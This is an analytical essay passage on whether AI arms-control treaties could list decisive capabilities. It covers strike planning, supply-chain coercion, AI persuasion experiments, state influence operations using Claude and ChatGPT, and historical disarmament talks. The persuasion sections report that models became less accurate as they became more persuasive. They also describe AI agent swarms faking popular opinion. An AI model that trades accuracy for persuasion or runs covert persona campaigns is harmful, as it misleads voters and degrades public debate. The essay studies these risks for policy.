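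A cap on military schedulers alone would have little effect if a contractor could use a better one. Civilian airlines and shipping companies carried troops and cargo to the Gulf in 1990, and such a cap would let them plan those movements with any software. Extending the cap to contractors would affect much of the world's freight. DART also shows how hard it would be to identify the capability to restrict. It combined a database, a map display, network links and transport simulations, and a negotiator would have struggled to choose among them. An inspector would see only office computers. Vaynman and Volpe left logistics out of their study of arms control, so its record of past treaties offers no model for this domain.

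A narrower entry might cover only planning tools connected to strike systems, meaning software that sends a target and a choice of weapon over a data link to the weapon or its crew. Parcel companies have no such link, so the entry would not restrict civilian freight. Inspectors would look for a connection between two systems instead of assessing the quality of an algorithm. The limit could be a minimum delay between the finished plan and the order to fire, such as 20 minutes, which would remove most of the speed that makes these tools dangerous to mobile launchers.

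This would become difficult if one tool could plan both attacks and aircraft movements, as the Air Force's description of its experiments suggests. ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026) quotes the Air Force as counting both "long-range kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to hitting it) and moving aircraft to new bases as problems that call for a battle course of action. The tool would fall under the cap only while it was linked to the weapons. Its owner could build the link, leave it switched off during inspections and turn it on in a crisis. Or an officer could read the plan on one screen and type it into another computer. If that took two minutes, the missile attack in the earlier example would take eight minutes instead of six, still a third of the original time. A rule requiring a delay could also cover plans typed in by hand, but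 only someone with access to a command centre's records could tell whether the staff had waited.

Missile defence would need an exception too, since a defender cannot wait 20 minutes to assign an interceptor. Some launchers can fire both defensive and offensive missiles, which would make the exception hard to police.

This entry would not cover AI tools for forecasting, routing convoys or managing spare parts, because none of them has to send anything to a weapon. The better-supplied army could obey the rule throughout a long war and still repair 80 vehicles a week to its rival's 60.

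## Economic warfare and influence operations

Economic warfare uses trade, finance and supplies to hurt a rival, for example by withholding a material the rival cannot replace. Influence operations are attempts to change what people in another country believe or do, usually while hiding who is behind them. Both can make a state concede without the use of weapons.

Weapons treaties leave out economic warfare and influence operations for several reasons. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force, but the conference that drafted it in 1945 rejected a Brazilian proposal to add economic measures. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention. Much of the activity also happens in peacetime, when the laws of war do not apply, and its tools have ordinary uses. Banks use supply-chain analysis to judge borrowers,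 and political campaigns use chatbots to answer voters' questions. A list of capped domains copied from past arms treaties would therefore omit both fields.

### How dependence becomes leverage

Ding and Dafoe illustrate dependency with the British blockade of 1914–18, which cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates. Germany needed nitrates for fertiliser as well as explosives, but it did not run out of explosives. In 1913 the chemical company BASF had opened a plant that made ammonia from nitrogen in the air. During the war German industry expanded the process and turned the ammonia into nitric acid for shells. Farms went short of fertiliser, food became scarce, and the blockade as a whole helped to exhaust Germany by 1918. A British planner who looked only at trade figures in 1914 would still have overestimated the leverage that nitrates gave, because it also depended on how fast chemists could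 scale up a process that was one year old.

Rare earths, a more recent case, are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. The ores are fairly common, but China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced steep tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Ford shut a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. By July the United States had lifted its new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China, as part of a deal that also restarted rare-earth shipments. In October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Trump announced a further 100 percent tariff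 in response, and three weeks later the two governments agreed to suspend the new measures for a year.

A few licensing rules gave China enough leverage to change American policy within months. The United States made concessions on other trade restrictions, but it did not change its alliances or military posture. Each use of such leverage also gives buyers a reason to find other suppliers. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan helped to finance Lynas, an Australian mining company that became the largest rare earth producer outside China.

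The supplier can try to slow this search for alternatives, sometimes with an influence operation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that in 2022 a network of fake accounts attacked Lynas over its planned processing plant in Texas. The network then targeted two other companies, one Canadian and one American, that had announced new production. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant investigated the network and concluded that it aimed to damage competitors that threatened China's dominance of the market.

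### What a better tool would add

Finding a dependency is partly a search problem. Suppose a country buys drone motors from four companies. All four buy their magnets from two makers, and both makers buy one metal from a single refinery. A table of direct suppliers would miss the refinery, but a tool that traced the supply chain through customs records, company filings and shipping data would find it. The tool could then estimate the damage if the refinery closed. If the country has three months of stocks and a new refinery takes 18 months to build, the shortage would last 15 months. Governments do not always know their own dependencies, as the Pentagon found with the rayon fibre in its missiles.

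AI has contributed to this kind of work in at least one documented case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used the company's Claude models throughout its operations. The group stole the development software for a military drone's vision system, spent several days reverse-engineering it, and recovered the system's parts list and the suppliers its maker depended on. The case shows that a state's spies thought supplier dependencies were worth extracting, but it involves one product, studied with stolen data, and doesn't show that AI did the analysis better than a skilled engineer would have.

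Designing sanctions means choosing measures that hurt the target much more than the sender. Suppose one embargo would cost the target $10 billion and the sender $8 billion, and another would cost them $6 billion and $1 billion. A sender willing to lose only $2 billion should choose the second. With thousands of products and dozens of allies, there are far too many combinations for officials to compare. The best choice also depends on what other countries do. If a neutral supplier replaced two thirds of the goods under the second embargo, the target's loss would fall from $6 billion to $2 billion. An AI tool can search combinations quickly, but it would also have to predict the choices of foreign companies and governments, on which there is much less data.

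The target of an embargo could use the same kind of tool to look for the cheapest way round it through neutral ports, front companies and relabelled parts. Customs officers in the country imposing the embargo could use it to look for suspicious patterns in trade. It isn't obvious who would gain more, but evaders may have an edge because they can register a new front company in days, while a government may take months to identify it and add it to a sanctions list.

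In financial markets, a government could sell a rival's currency just before announcing sanctions, or use a trading tool to find when a fixed exchange rate would be hardest to defend. Speculators forced Britain out of the European exchange-rate mechanism in a single day in September 1992. Britain changed its monetary policy as a result, but not its foreign policy. A government under attack can also suspend trading, restrict the movement of capital or borrow from friendly central banks. As the attacker's trades grow, they move prices against it, which limits what even a perfect forecast could earn.

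Except for the espionage case, these are arguments about what a tool could do with good data. They deserve less weight than measured results such as the Air Force's scores for planning software.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A state might be able to dominate the world without coercing anyone if its economy became large enough. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines this route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay it calls speculative. The route interests Forethought because the leading country would not have to attack anyone or break any international norm.

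The argument starts from the way economies grow. Under exponential growth every country expands by a constant percentage, so if two countries grow at the same rate, the larger stays the same number of times bigger. Forethought thinks that AGI able to do both mental and physical work would change this, because a country could turn its output into more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. The essay models this with the equation

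Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, Y(t) is its output after t years and k is a constant. In this equation a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. The following figures apply it to two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1, using an invented k of 0.01.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
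|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output by year 50, so it can apply only before growth reaches some physical limit. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade weakens the argument because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. If everyone else traded freely, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from the rest. Forethought considers this plausible for whoever leads in AI. It notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. This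 roughly works if the increase applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 73 percent of world output. Applied to the share itself, it would give an impossible 200 percent. The British example also suggests that a lead can be lost, since Germany and the United States later copied British industry and overtook it.

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other foreign suppliers. Forethought supposes that if a country with more than half of world output cut off all trade, every country's output might fall to a third of its previous level. The leading country would still have more than half of the total. It could threaten to cut off trade to negotiate terms that kept its lead, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

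The objection that Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader. They could train their models on the outputs of the leader's AI, take apart its robots or hack its companies. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph of how performance rose with computation, was enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce. The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to run factories in Germany, for example, and the new robots would end up there. To stop this, Washington would have to block profitable sales on a huge scale. Forethought thinks that might happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

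A bloc that did this would also set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal economies could outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought gives this objection less weight, since a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while ahead would keep its advantage after others caught up in technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of the solar system's resources.

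Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* deliberately leaves out the possibility that rivals would use force. A commenter on the LessWrong version thinks even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. They also argue that spying and leaks happen at a human pace, which might be too slow to matter once AI is improving itself. RAND researchers describe the same disagreement about whether early leads in AGI would last or erode as others invest and imitate, and note that the debate often relies on competing intuitions.

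Current conditions favour the spread of technology. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, so neither country employs all the people who could reproduce a breakthrough. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the industrial revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and presents technology exports as a way to establish American dominance. Exports might well bring the United States revenue and influence, but on Forethought's reasoning they would also make it harder for the country to outgrow others.

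The main weakness of the growth argument, when applied to a list of capped narrow tools, is that it depends on AI that can do nearly all kinds of work, which a generality limit would rule out. Many separate narrow tools could still raise output a great deal, but they would speed up growth only in the jobs they covered, and the remaining jobs would limit overall growth.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

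The evidence on influence is much better than the evidence on economic coercion, because researchers can measure whether a conversation with AI changes someone's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) draws on 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their view, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

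In an average condition, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with the control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

Two of the findings pose a problem for a treaty that caps training computation. A tenfold increase in computation added only about 1.6 points, while extra training for persuasion raised a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The small model's original training took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, below the ceiling of 10^24 in the draft treaty on superintelligence. Anyone with a copy can do the extra training without repeating the original training.

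The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. As the models became more persuasive, their claims became less reliable. Claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate 62 percent of the time when it was told to use information, compared with 78 percent otherwise.

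Lin and colleagues tested AI chatbots on voters before real elections in an experiment published in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

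The American effect was small but larger than campaigns usually achieve. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising realistically shifts less than one percentage point of the vote, and report that about a third of the chatbots' effect remained after a month. The differences between countries fit the explanation that people are harder to persuade when they already know a lot about the choice, as most Americans did about Trump by late 2024.

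Newer experiments compare AI with the best human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI still shifted participants' views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also got participants to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did. The AI wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, so the researchers then limited it to a human length and speed. Its lead over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then, disappeared.

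The same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after they had discussed political issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The 1.9-point figure is the most relevant to lasting changes in public opinion, although a persuader who could talk to the same people every week might have a larger effect.

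Changing minds also differs from getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to consider signing real petitions. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The methods that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the AI mainly got existing supporters to act. A foreign government might find mobilizing supporters more useful than converting opponents, since a protest movement can grow without any change in public opinion.

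### From a willing participant to a rival government

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part, and researchers paid most of them for their time. A foreign government would first have to find an audience. Suppose it held conversations with one voter in 20, gained ten extra supporters for every hundred voters it reached, and kept a third of that effect until election day. It would gain 0.05 × 10 × 1/3, or about 0.17 percentage points of the vote. That could decide an extremely close election but very few others. The new leaders would then have to change the policy the foreign government cared about, and that government's opponents would be running their own campaigns.

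Just 1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the content from Russia's operation on the platform during the 2016 American election, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, according to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They worry that AI could remove the limits of such human-run campaigns. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, work toward shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little supervision and can operate across platforms. One operator might run thousands of these agents.

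A swarm could make an opinion look popular by having what seem to be many independent people express it. People often follow the views of those around them, so the swarm would not have to win an argument in a nine-minute conversation. It could also fill the web with false articles so that future AI models learn from them. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Russian Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites with few human readers, as a sign that someone is already trying this. They say most of the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, also treats swarms as a plausible near-future danger whose full capabilities are still emerging.

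State operations documented in 2026 are less sophisticated. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce daily material for a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Claude wrote scripts, staff contracts and criteria for scoring employees' articles, and recommended which employees to keep or fire. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept it. Three accounts linked to Iranian propaganda bodies used Claude to plan what they called cognitive warfare. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages and supported whichever political side was paying.

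OpenAI has found similar activity. One group of accounts, probably working for Chinese provincial governments, posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian campaign controlled a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for.

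Few of these operations reached many real people. OpenAI put the data-centre campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a standard measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Anthropic put the French network one category higher, and found the widest real audiences where state media, including FM radio and global television, carried the material. But both companies know about only the operations they catch, and they shut some of those down before an audience could form. OpenAI notes that Chinese strategy emphasises open models run on the operators' own computers, which an American company cannot monitor.

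### Overrated fields or the gravest omissions

Sceptics have a strong case on covert campaigns. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it remains uncertain whether they affect public opinion. Producing more posts achieves little if nobody reads them. The title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased, and one known to belong to a hostile government would presumably do worse still. Economic coercion has a similar weakness, because the victim usually notices and starts looking for substitutes.

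People who consider these fields the most serious omissions can point out that nuclear weapons offer little protection against them. Fearon's argument that a weaker nuclear power could resist coercion assumes a threat serious enough to justify a nuclear reply. If a country's share of the world economy shrank every year, or its citizens slowly lost trust in their courts and elections, a nuclear reply would never become credible.

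They can add that reaching an audience may stop being the usual bottleneck. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general chatbots every week, and some of those conversations are about politics. In their work on debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies building the most persuasive models could tilt political contests by choosing which positions the models will argue for. If one country's companies supplied most of the chatbots used in a rival country, their government could press them to shift a few answers slightly, without needing fake accounts. Each user would then hear the new version many times.

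This last possibility is the strongest reason to list influence, and experiments limited to a single conversation provide little evidence about it. The covert campaigns caught so far have not come close to producing a decisive advantage. Economic coercion has achieved more, but only limited concessions, and the main way economics could bring lasting dominance is through general AI rather than a narrow trade tool.

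Negotiators could easily have named economic warfare and influence operations in advance. China's five-year plan of 2021 named high-end rare-earth materials as a priority, and governments have complained about each other's propaganda for as long as there has been mass media. But arms control officials would probably regard both fields as somebody else's subject, since trade ministries deal with export rules and many governments try to keep security officials away from political speech.

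### Whether a cap could leave ordinary life alone

A cap on tools that analyse supply chains would do considerable damage. Companies need them to avoid shortages, and governments need them to find their own weak points before a rival does. The country most exposed to an embargo would therefore lose the most from the cap. An exemption for defensive use would not help, because a government searches for its own dependencies in the same way a rival would.

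States have had more success with rules about what a government does with its leverage. The World Trade Organization ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths in 2014, and China dropped them the following year. But China presented its 2025 controls as a matter of national security, for which trade law makes a broad exception. A treaty could narrow that exception without regulating any software, but the United States relies on the same exception to keep advanced chips from China.

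Persuasion is convenient to cap because it can be measured by how many points a conversation moves people compared with a control group. But ordinary chatbots already exceed the 8.3 points that elite debaters achieved before coaching. A treaty that set the limit there would cover the models that people use for homework and tax returns, along with any model that a charity or a political party used to make its case.

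Slowing the AI down would not require anyone to judge what it says. In the debating experiment, limiting it to replies of about 55 words after a 92-second delay was enough to remove its advantage over coached debaters. Applying that limit to every conversation would make chatbots almost useless for other purposes. If the rule covered only political conversations, someone would have to decide which ones were political, and domestic campaigns would fall under it too. The rule also wouldn't limit the number of conversations, so a slowed-down AI could still talk to a million people at once, while a human debater can talk to only one.

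Schroeder and colleagues would prefer platforms to look for coordination, by detecting groups of accounts that behave in statistically suspicious ways, whatever opinions they express. A treaty could build on this by forbidding governments to run fake personas in other countries. The ban would still allow advertising and open political argument, although detectors might sometimes mistake a real protest movement for a swarm of fake accounts. But it would not cover a licensed radio station in Bangui, with real staff, that broadcast Russia's talking points to more people than most of the fake accounts reached.

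## Why states keep decisive capabilities out of treaties

Negotiators need little foresight to name logistics, economic warfare or propaganda in a treaty. But the third premise of the case against lists is that governments will keep a domain off the list if they expect it to be decisive.

### The argument for deliberate omission

A state that expects to lead in a domain refuses to cap it, because a cap would take away that lead. A state that expects to fall behind has more reason to want a cap, but asking for one reveals where it feels weak, and its rival may respond by investing more in that domain. A government that feared for its submarines might therefore say nothing about submarine tracking, or hide it in a long list of other requests. The two sides would then mostly agree to cap domains in which neither expects to gain much.

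A simple model makes the argument more precise. Suppose two states could race in a domain. The winner gains G, the loser loses L, and each spends C on the race. A treaty that both obey leaves each at zero. A state that puts its chance of winning at p expects the race to bring it pG − (1 − p)L − C. It prefers the treaty when that sum is negative, which happens when

p < (L + C) / (G + L)

The figures below are invented.

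| Domain | G | L | C | The state signs if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor weapon | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Decisive weapon | 100 | 100 | 10 | 55% |
| Decisive weapon, defeat especially feared | 100 | 300 | 10 | 77.5% |

A state will sign a cap on the minor weapon unless it is certain to win the race, because winning would only repay the cost of racing. Two states that knew they were evenly matched would also sign a cap on the decisive weapon, but neither would sign if each put its own chance of winning at 60 percent, as two confident general staffs easily might. A strong fear of defeat makes agreement easier, since even a fairly confident state will then sign.

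The argument works best when a domain is decisive and at least one side expects to win it. The model also assumes that a cap leaves the two sides level, but a side that is ahead might willingly sign a treaty that froze its lead.

### Forty-four attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) surveys attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, with 44 entries in its summary table. It explains the outcomes by how desirable and how feasible each restraint was. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against its "horribleness", meaning the suffering, civilian deaths or instability it causes. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and check on each other, and how many of them have to agree. Fear of retaliation in kind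 strongly affected the outcomes, while a treaty's legal status had little effect.

They think military value matters most in determining whether states want to restrict a weapon. States will be reluctant, though not always unwilling, to give up a weapon that provides a critical advantage. Poison gas is their best evidence, because treaties banned its use before both world wars. In 1915 Germany was desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, did not yet know how little gas would achieve, and feared that France might use it first. By 1939 every major power had gas and knew that it would not change the outcome of a battle, and they hardly used it against each other. Fear of retaliation also held them back, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of military value, but it shows that a treaty alone was not enough to prevent the use of gas.

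The table records each restraint's motive and outcome but not the weapon's military value, which readers have to judge for themselves. By a rough count, 25 of the 44 restraints broadly succeeded, six failed, six were short-lived or later collapsed, four had mixed or partial success, and the outcome of three is unknown. Four of the six failures involved weapons that proved very useful: the crossbow, bombers and, twice, submarines. Many of the successes involved things armies could easily do without, such as poisoned bullets or bases on the moon. Japan's rulers did let firearms fall out of use for about 250 years, but they faced no serious enemy at home or abroad.

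Nuclear weapons fit the claim less well. They are the most decisive weapons in the table, yet at least eight of the agreements listed restrain them or the missiles that carry them, and Scharre and Lamberth rate all eight as successful at least for a time. These agreements limited numbers, tests, locations or the spread of the weapons to other countries, but none took nuclear weapons away from the United States or the Soviet Union. The survey therefore supports the claim that states resist giving up decisive weapons, but not the stronger claim that they refuse to name or limit them.

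This is encouraging for capability caps, which are limits rather than bans, but caps may be harder to accept than warhead limits. A superpower with 6,000 warheads could still destroy its rival, so it gave up little security by accepting that ceiling, whereas a navy that had to make its submarine tracker worse might lose what made the tracker valuable.

Leading states also include decisive capabilities in agreements when the rules mainly bind others. Scharre and Lamberth describe the groups that restrict missile and arms exports as, in effect, "security cartels", because many members own the weapons they are trying to keep from everyone else. Such an agreement would not help a rival already outside the group.

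The table probably overstates how willing states are to accept limits, because it counts only attempts to limit weapons. Radar and the machine gun have no entries of their own. The largest attempt to identify the most dangerous weapons in advance, made in Geneva in the 1930s, also has no entry of its own.

### The World Disarmament Conference

About sixty states met in Geneva in February 1932 under the League of Nations. Many delegates feared a sudden attack with tanks and bombers, and hoped that removing such weapons would leave every country easier to defend than to invade. On 22 April the conference approved "qualitative disarmament", which meant choosing classes of weapon to prohibit or place under international control. It asked separate land, naval and air commissions to identify which weapons were most offensive, most effective against national defences or most threatening to civilians.

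The land commission agreed that any gun could serve attack or defence and that bigger guns were more offensive, but did not agree where to draw the line. According to the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), one group of delegations thought guns above about 100 millimetres in calibre threatened national defence, another set the threshold at 155 and a third at 220. Others thought guns throughout this range were more necessary to defence than threatening to it.

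The commission also disagreed about tanks. Many delegations wanted to include all of them. Britain proposed a line at 25 tons, roughly twice the weight of its standard tank. France argued that only tanks of at least 70 tons should count, because lighter ones could not attack permanent fortifications. That threshold was just above the weight of France's heaviest tank, the 69-tonne Char 2C.

The experts could not agree on a technical difference between a tank and an armoured car. Gibson, the acting chairman of the American delegation, reported to Washington that an American colonel on the expert committee blamed politics. The colonel thought the countries defeated in 1918 wanted to abolish every weapon the peace treaties denied them. France wanted no restrictions on mechanised warfare, Britain worried about its lighter vehicles, and Poland feared losing a means of defence against the Soviet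 Union. The colonel was not neutral, since the United States wanted tanks abolished and had few of its own, but the proposed limits fit this account well.

The naval commission also failed to agree on which weapons were offensive. Germany proposed to treat battleships as offensive if they exceeded 10,000 tons and carried guns of more than 11 inches. These were the limits that the Treaty of Versailles had imposed on Germany, and the German navy was building ships of exactly that official size. Hungary, which had no coast, wanted to class large river gunboats as offensive. Romania and Yugoslavia, which had such boats on the Danube, called them defensive.

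Some delegations did condemn weapons that they owned. Japan had aircraft carriers but classed them as offensive, while the United States and Britain defended theirs. The United States had a large submarine fleet but called submarines offensive, while France and Japan considered them essential to a weaker navy's defence. States seem to have protected the weapons they relied on most, rather than every weapon they owned. The naval report was inconclusive and merely recorded these differences, according to *Disarmament Overtures*, a news report from the time.

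The air commission decided that all air armaments could be used offensively to some extent, though it did not deny their defensive uses. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reported that the commission had already rejected, by 22 votes to seven, a German motion to class all military aviation as offensive and subject to abolition or international control. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to have an air force. Britain told the conference's members that it relied on aircraft more than any other power to police undeveloped regions, according to Hansard (1932), the record of the British Parliament.

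Only the committee on chemical and bacteriological weapons reached firm conclusions. Its 14 states met seven times in two weeks and agreed unanimously that gas was especially threatening to civilians. The League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932) explains that they included in this category every substance used to harm an enemy, whatever its chemistry. This was the easiest case because a 1925 protocol already prohibited the use of gas in war, and gas had caused less than 1 percent of the deaths in the First World War.

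In June President Herbert Hoover tried to rescue the talks by proposing to abolish all tanks, bombers and large mobile guns. The conference responded in July with a resolution to limit the size of tanks, but it did not set a maximum. Hitler withdrew Germany in October 1933, and the conference wound down the following year.

States failed to abolish offensive weapons partly because of a real technical difficulty: a tank that leads an invasion can also lead the counterattack. But Ter Borg (1992), in *Reducing Offensive Capabilities*, points out that Winston Churchill and the tank theorist J.F.C. Fuller had no doubt about which weapons to promote when they wanted to make attack decisive again, yet would not fully accept the distinction between offensive and defensive arms when it came to abolishing those weapons. Ter Borg concludes that the major powers' military experts gave up the chance to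 abolish them in order to save a handful of experimental tanks. Germany then built the tanks and bombers for its Blitzkrieg.

Ter Borg's further claim that the experts missed a chance to prevent war is doubtful, because Versailles had already banned German tanks and Germany was testing them secretly in the Soviet Union. A general ban would have needed better enforcement. But the conference is hard to dismiss as evidence about lists, because people had identified the decisive weapons several years before the war and governments still would not agree to ban them.

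### Why missile defences and germ weapons were different

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the best counterexample. Effective missile defences could have let one superpower attack the other without fear of retaliation, yet both agreed to strict limits of two sites each, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors per site.

In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected American calls to limit missile defences. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow, and the United States had not yet deployed one. Soviet leaders became more interested in a treaty after the US Senate narrowly approved an American system in 1969. By then the two nuclear forces were roughly equal, so neither side could be sure of winning a race in defences. Both also had reason to doubt the defences would work, because an attacker could overwhelm them with decoys and extra warheads. The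 United States shut down its only site in 1976, within months of completing it.

In the model, rough parity makes agreement more likely by keeping p near one half, fear of losing the race does so by raising L, and doubt about the weapon does so by lowering G. Lamberth and Scharre note that complicated rules could work between the superpowers because only two governments had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew, citing missiles from North Korea and Iran.

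The 1972 agreements that came out of the same talks did not limit missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States had tested these by 1968, the Soviet Union not until 1973. In 1970 Washington offered to ban their testing and deployment, with on-site inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. Moscow offered to ban their production and deployment but still allow testing, which would have let it catch up. Negotiators had foreseen this technology and discussed it by name, but the United States was ahead and neither side's offer was acceptable to the other.

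The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, is a weaker counterexample. President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, although tests in the Pacific suggested that they could infect people over a wide area. But the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and cheap germ weapons threatened to erode its lead because they would have helped poorer states more.

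The Biological Weapons Convention named an important capability, but the Soviet Union evidently still wanted that capability and kept it. It was building up a huge secret programme even as it signed the treaty, and continued the programme into the 1990s. The convention had no inspections to reveal this. Scharre and Lamberth rate the convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", which is generous given that one of the exceptions was a superpower.

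### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Parity between the United States and China is hard to judge. American companies build the strongest general AI systems, with Chinese companies some months behind, but that lead does not show which country has the better submarine tracker or strike planner. Each government can therefore be optimistic about its own chances, which in the model is enough to prevent a treaty.

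The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 quotes President Trump's goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". At the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, the United States preferred voluntary norms to binding prohibitions.

China sounds more open to limits. In a 2021 position paper, it asked major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. That is an easy request for a country that is behind, like Germany's motion against the air forces it was not allowed to have. China's specific proposals are narrower. In 2022 it suggested prohibiting autonomous weapons with five characteristics, including being impossible to stop once started and being able to expand their own abilities beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, China would give up very little, because few commanders would want a weapon they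 could not stop.

Both governments have backed away from even modest commitments on military AI as a whole. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, both endorsed a non-binding call to action on its responsible use. Three years later, at a follow-up summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed another non-binding declaration, but both governments declined.

Both governments fear losing, but that gives them a reason to agree to a treaty only if each expects the other to obey it. Otherwise, it gives them a reason to race harder. American opponents of AI arms control expect China to cheat, and the Soviet germ weapons programme is a precedent for such cheating. There is also less doubt about the usefulness of military AI than there was about missile defences. Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that armed forces might refuse limits because they saw AI as "game-changing",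 even if the hype exceeded their investment. Drones have since transformed the fighting in Ukraine, making it harder to doubt that AI is useful, at least on the battlefield.

The conditions are probably closest to being met for attacks on nuclear command systems. Neither country could be confident of disabling the other's system completely, and a country that tried and failed could lose its cities. Negotiators could also build on the 2024 statement on human control over nuclear launch.

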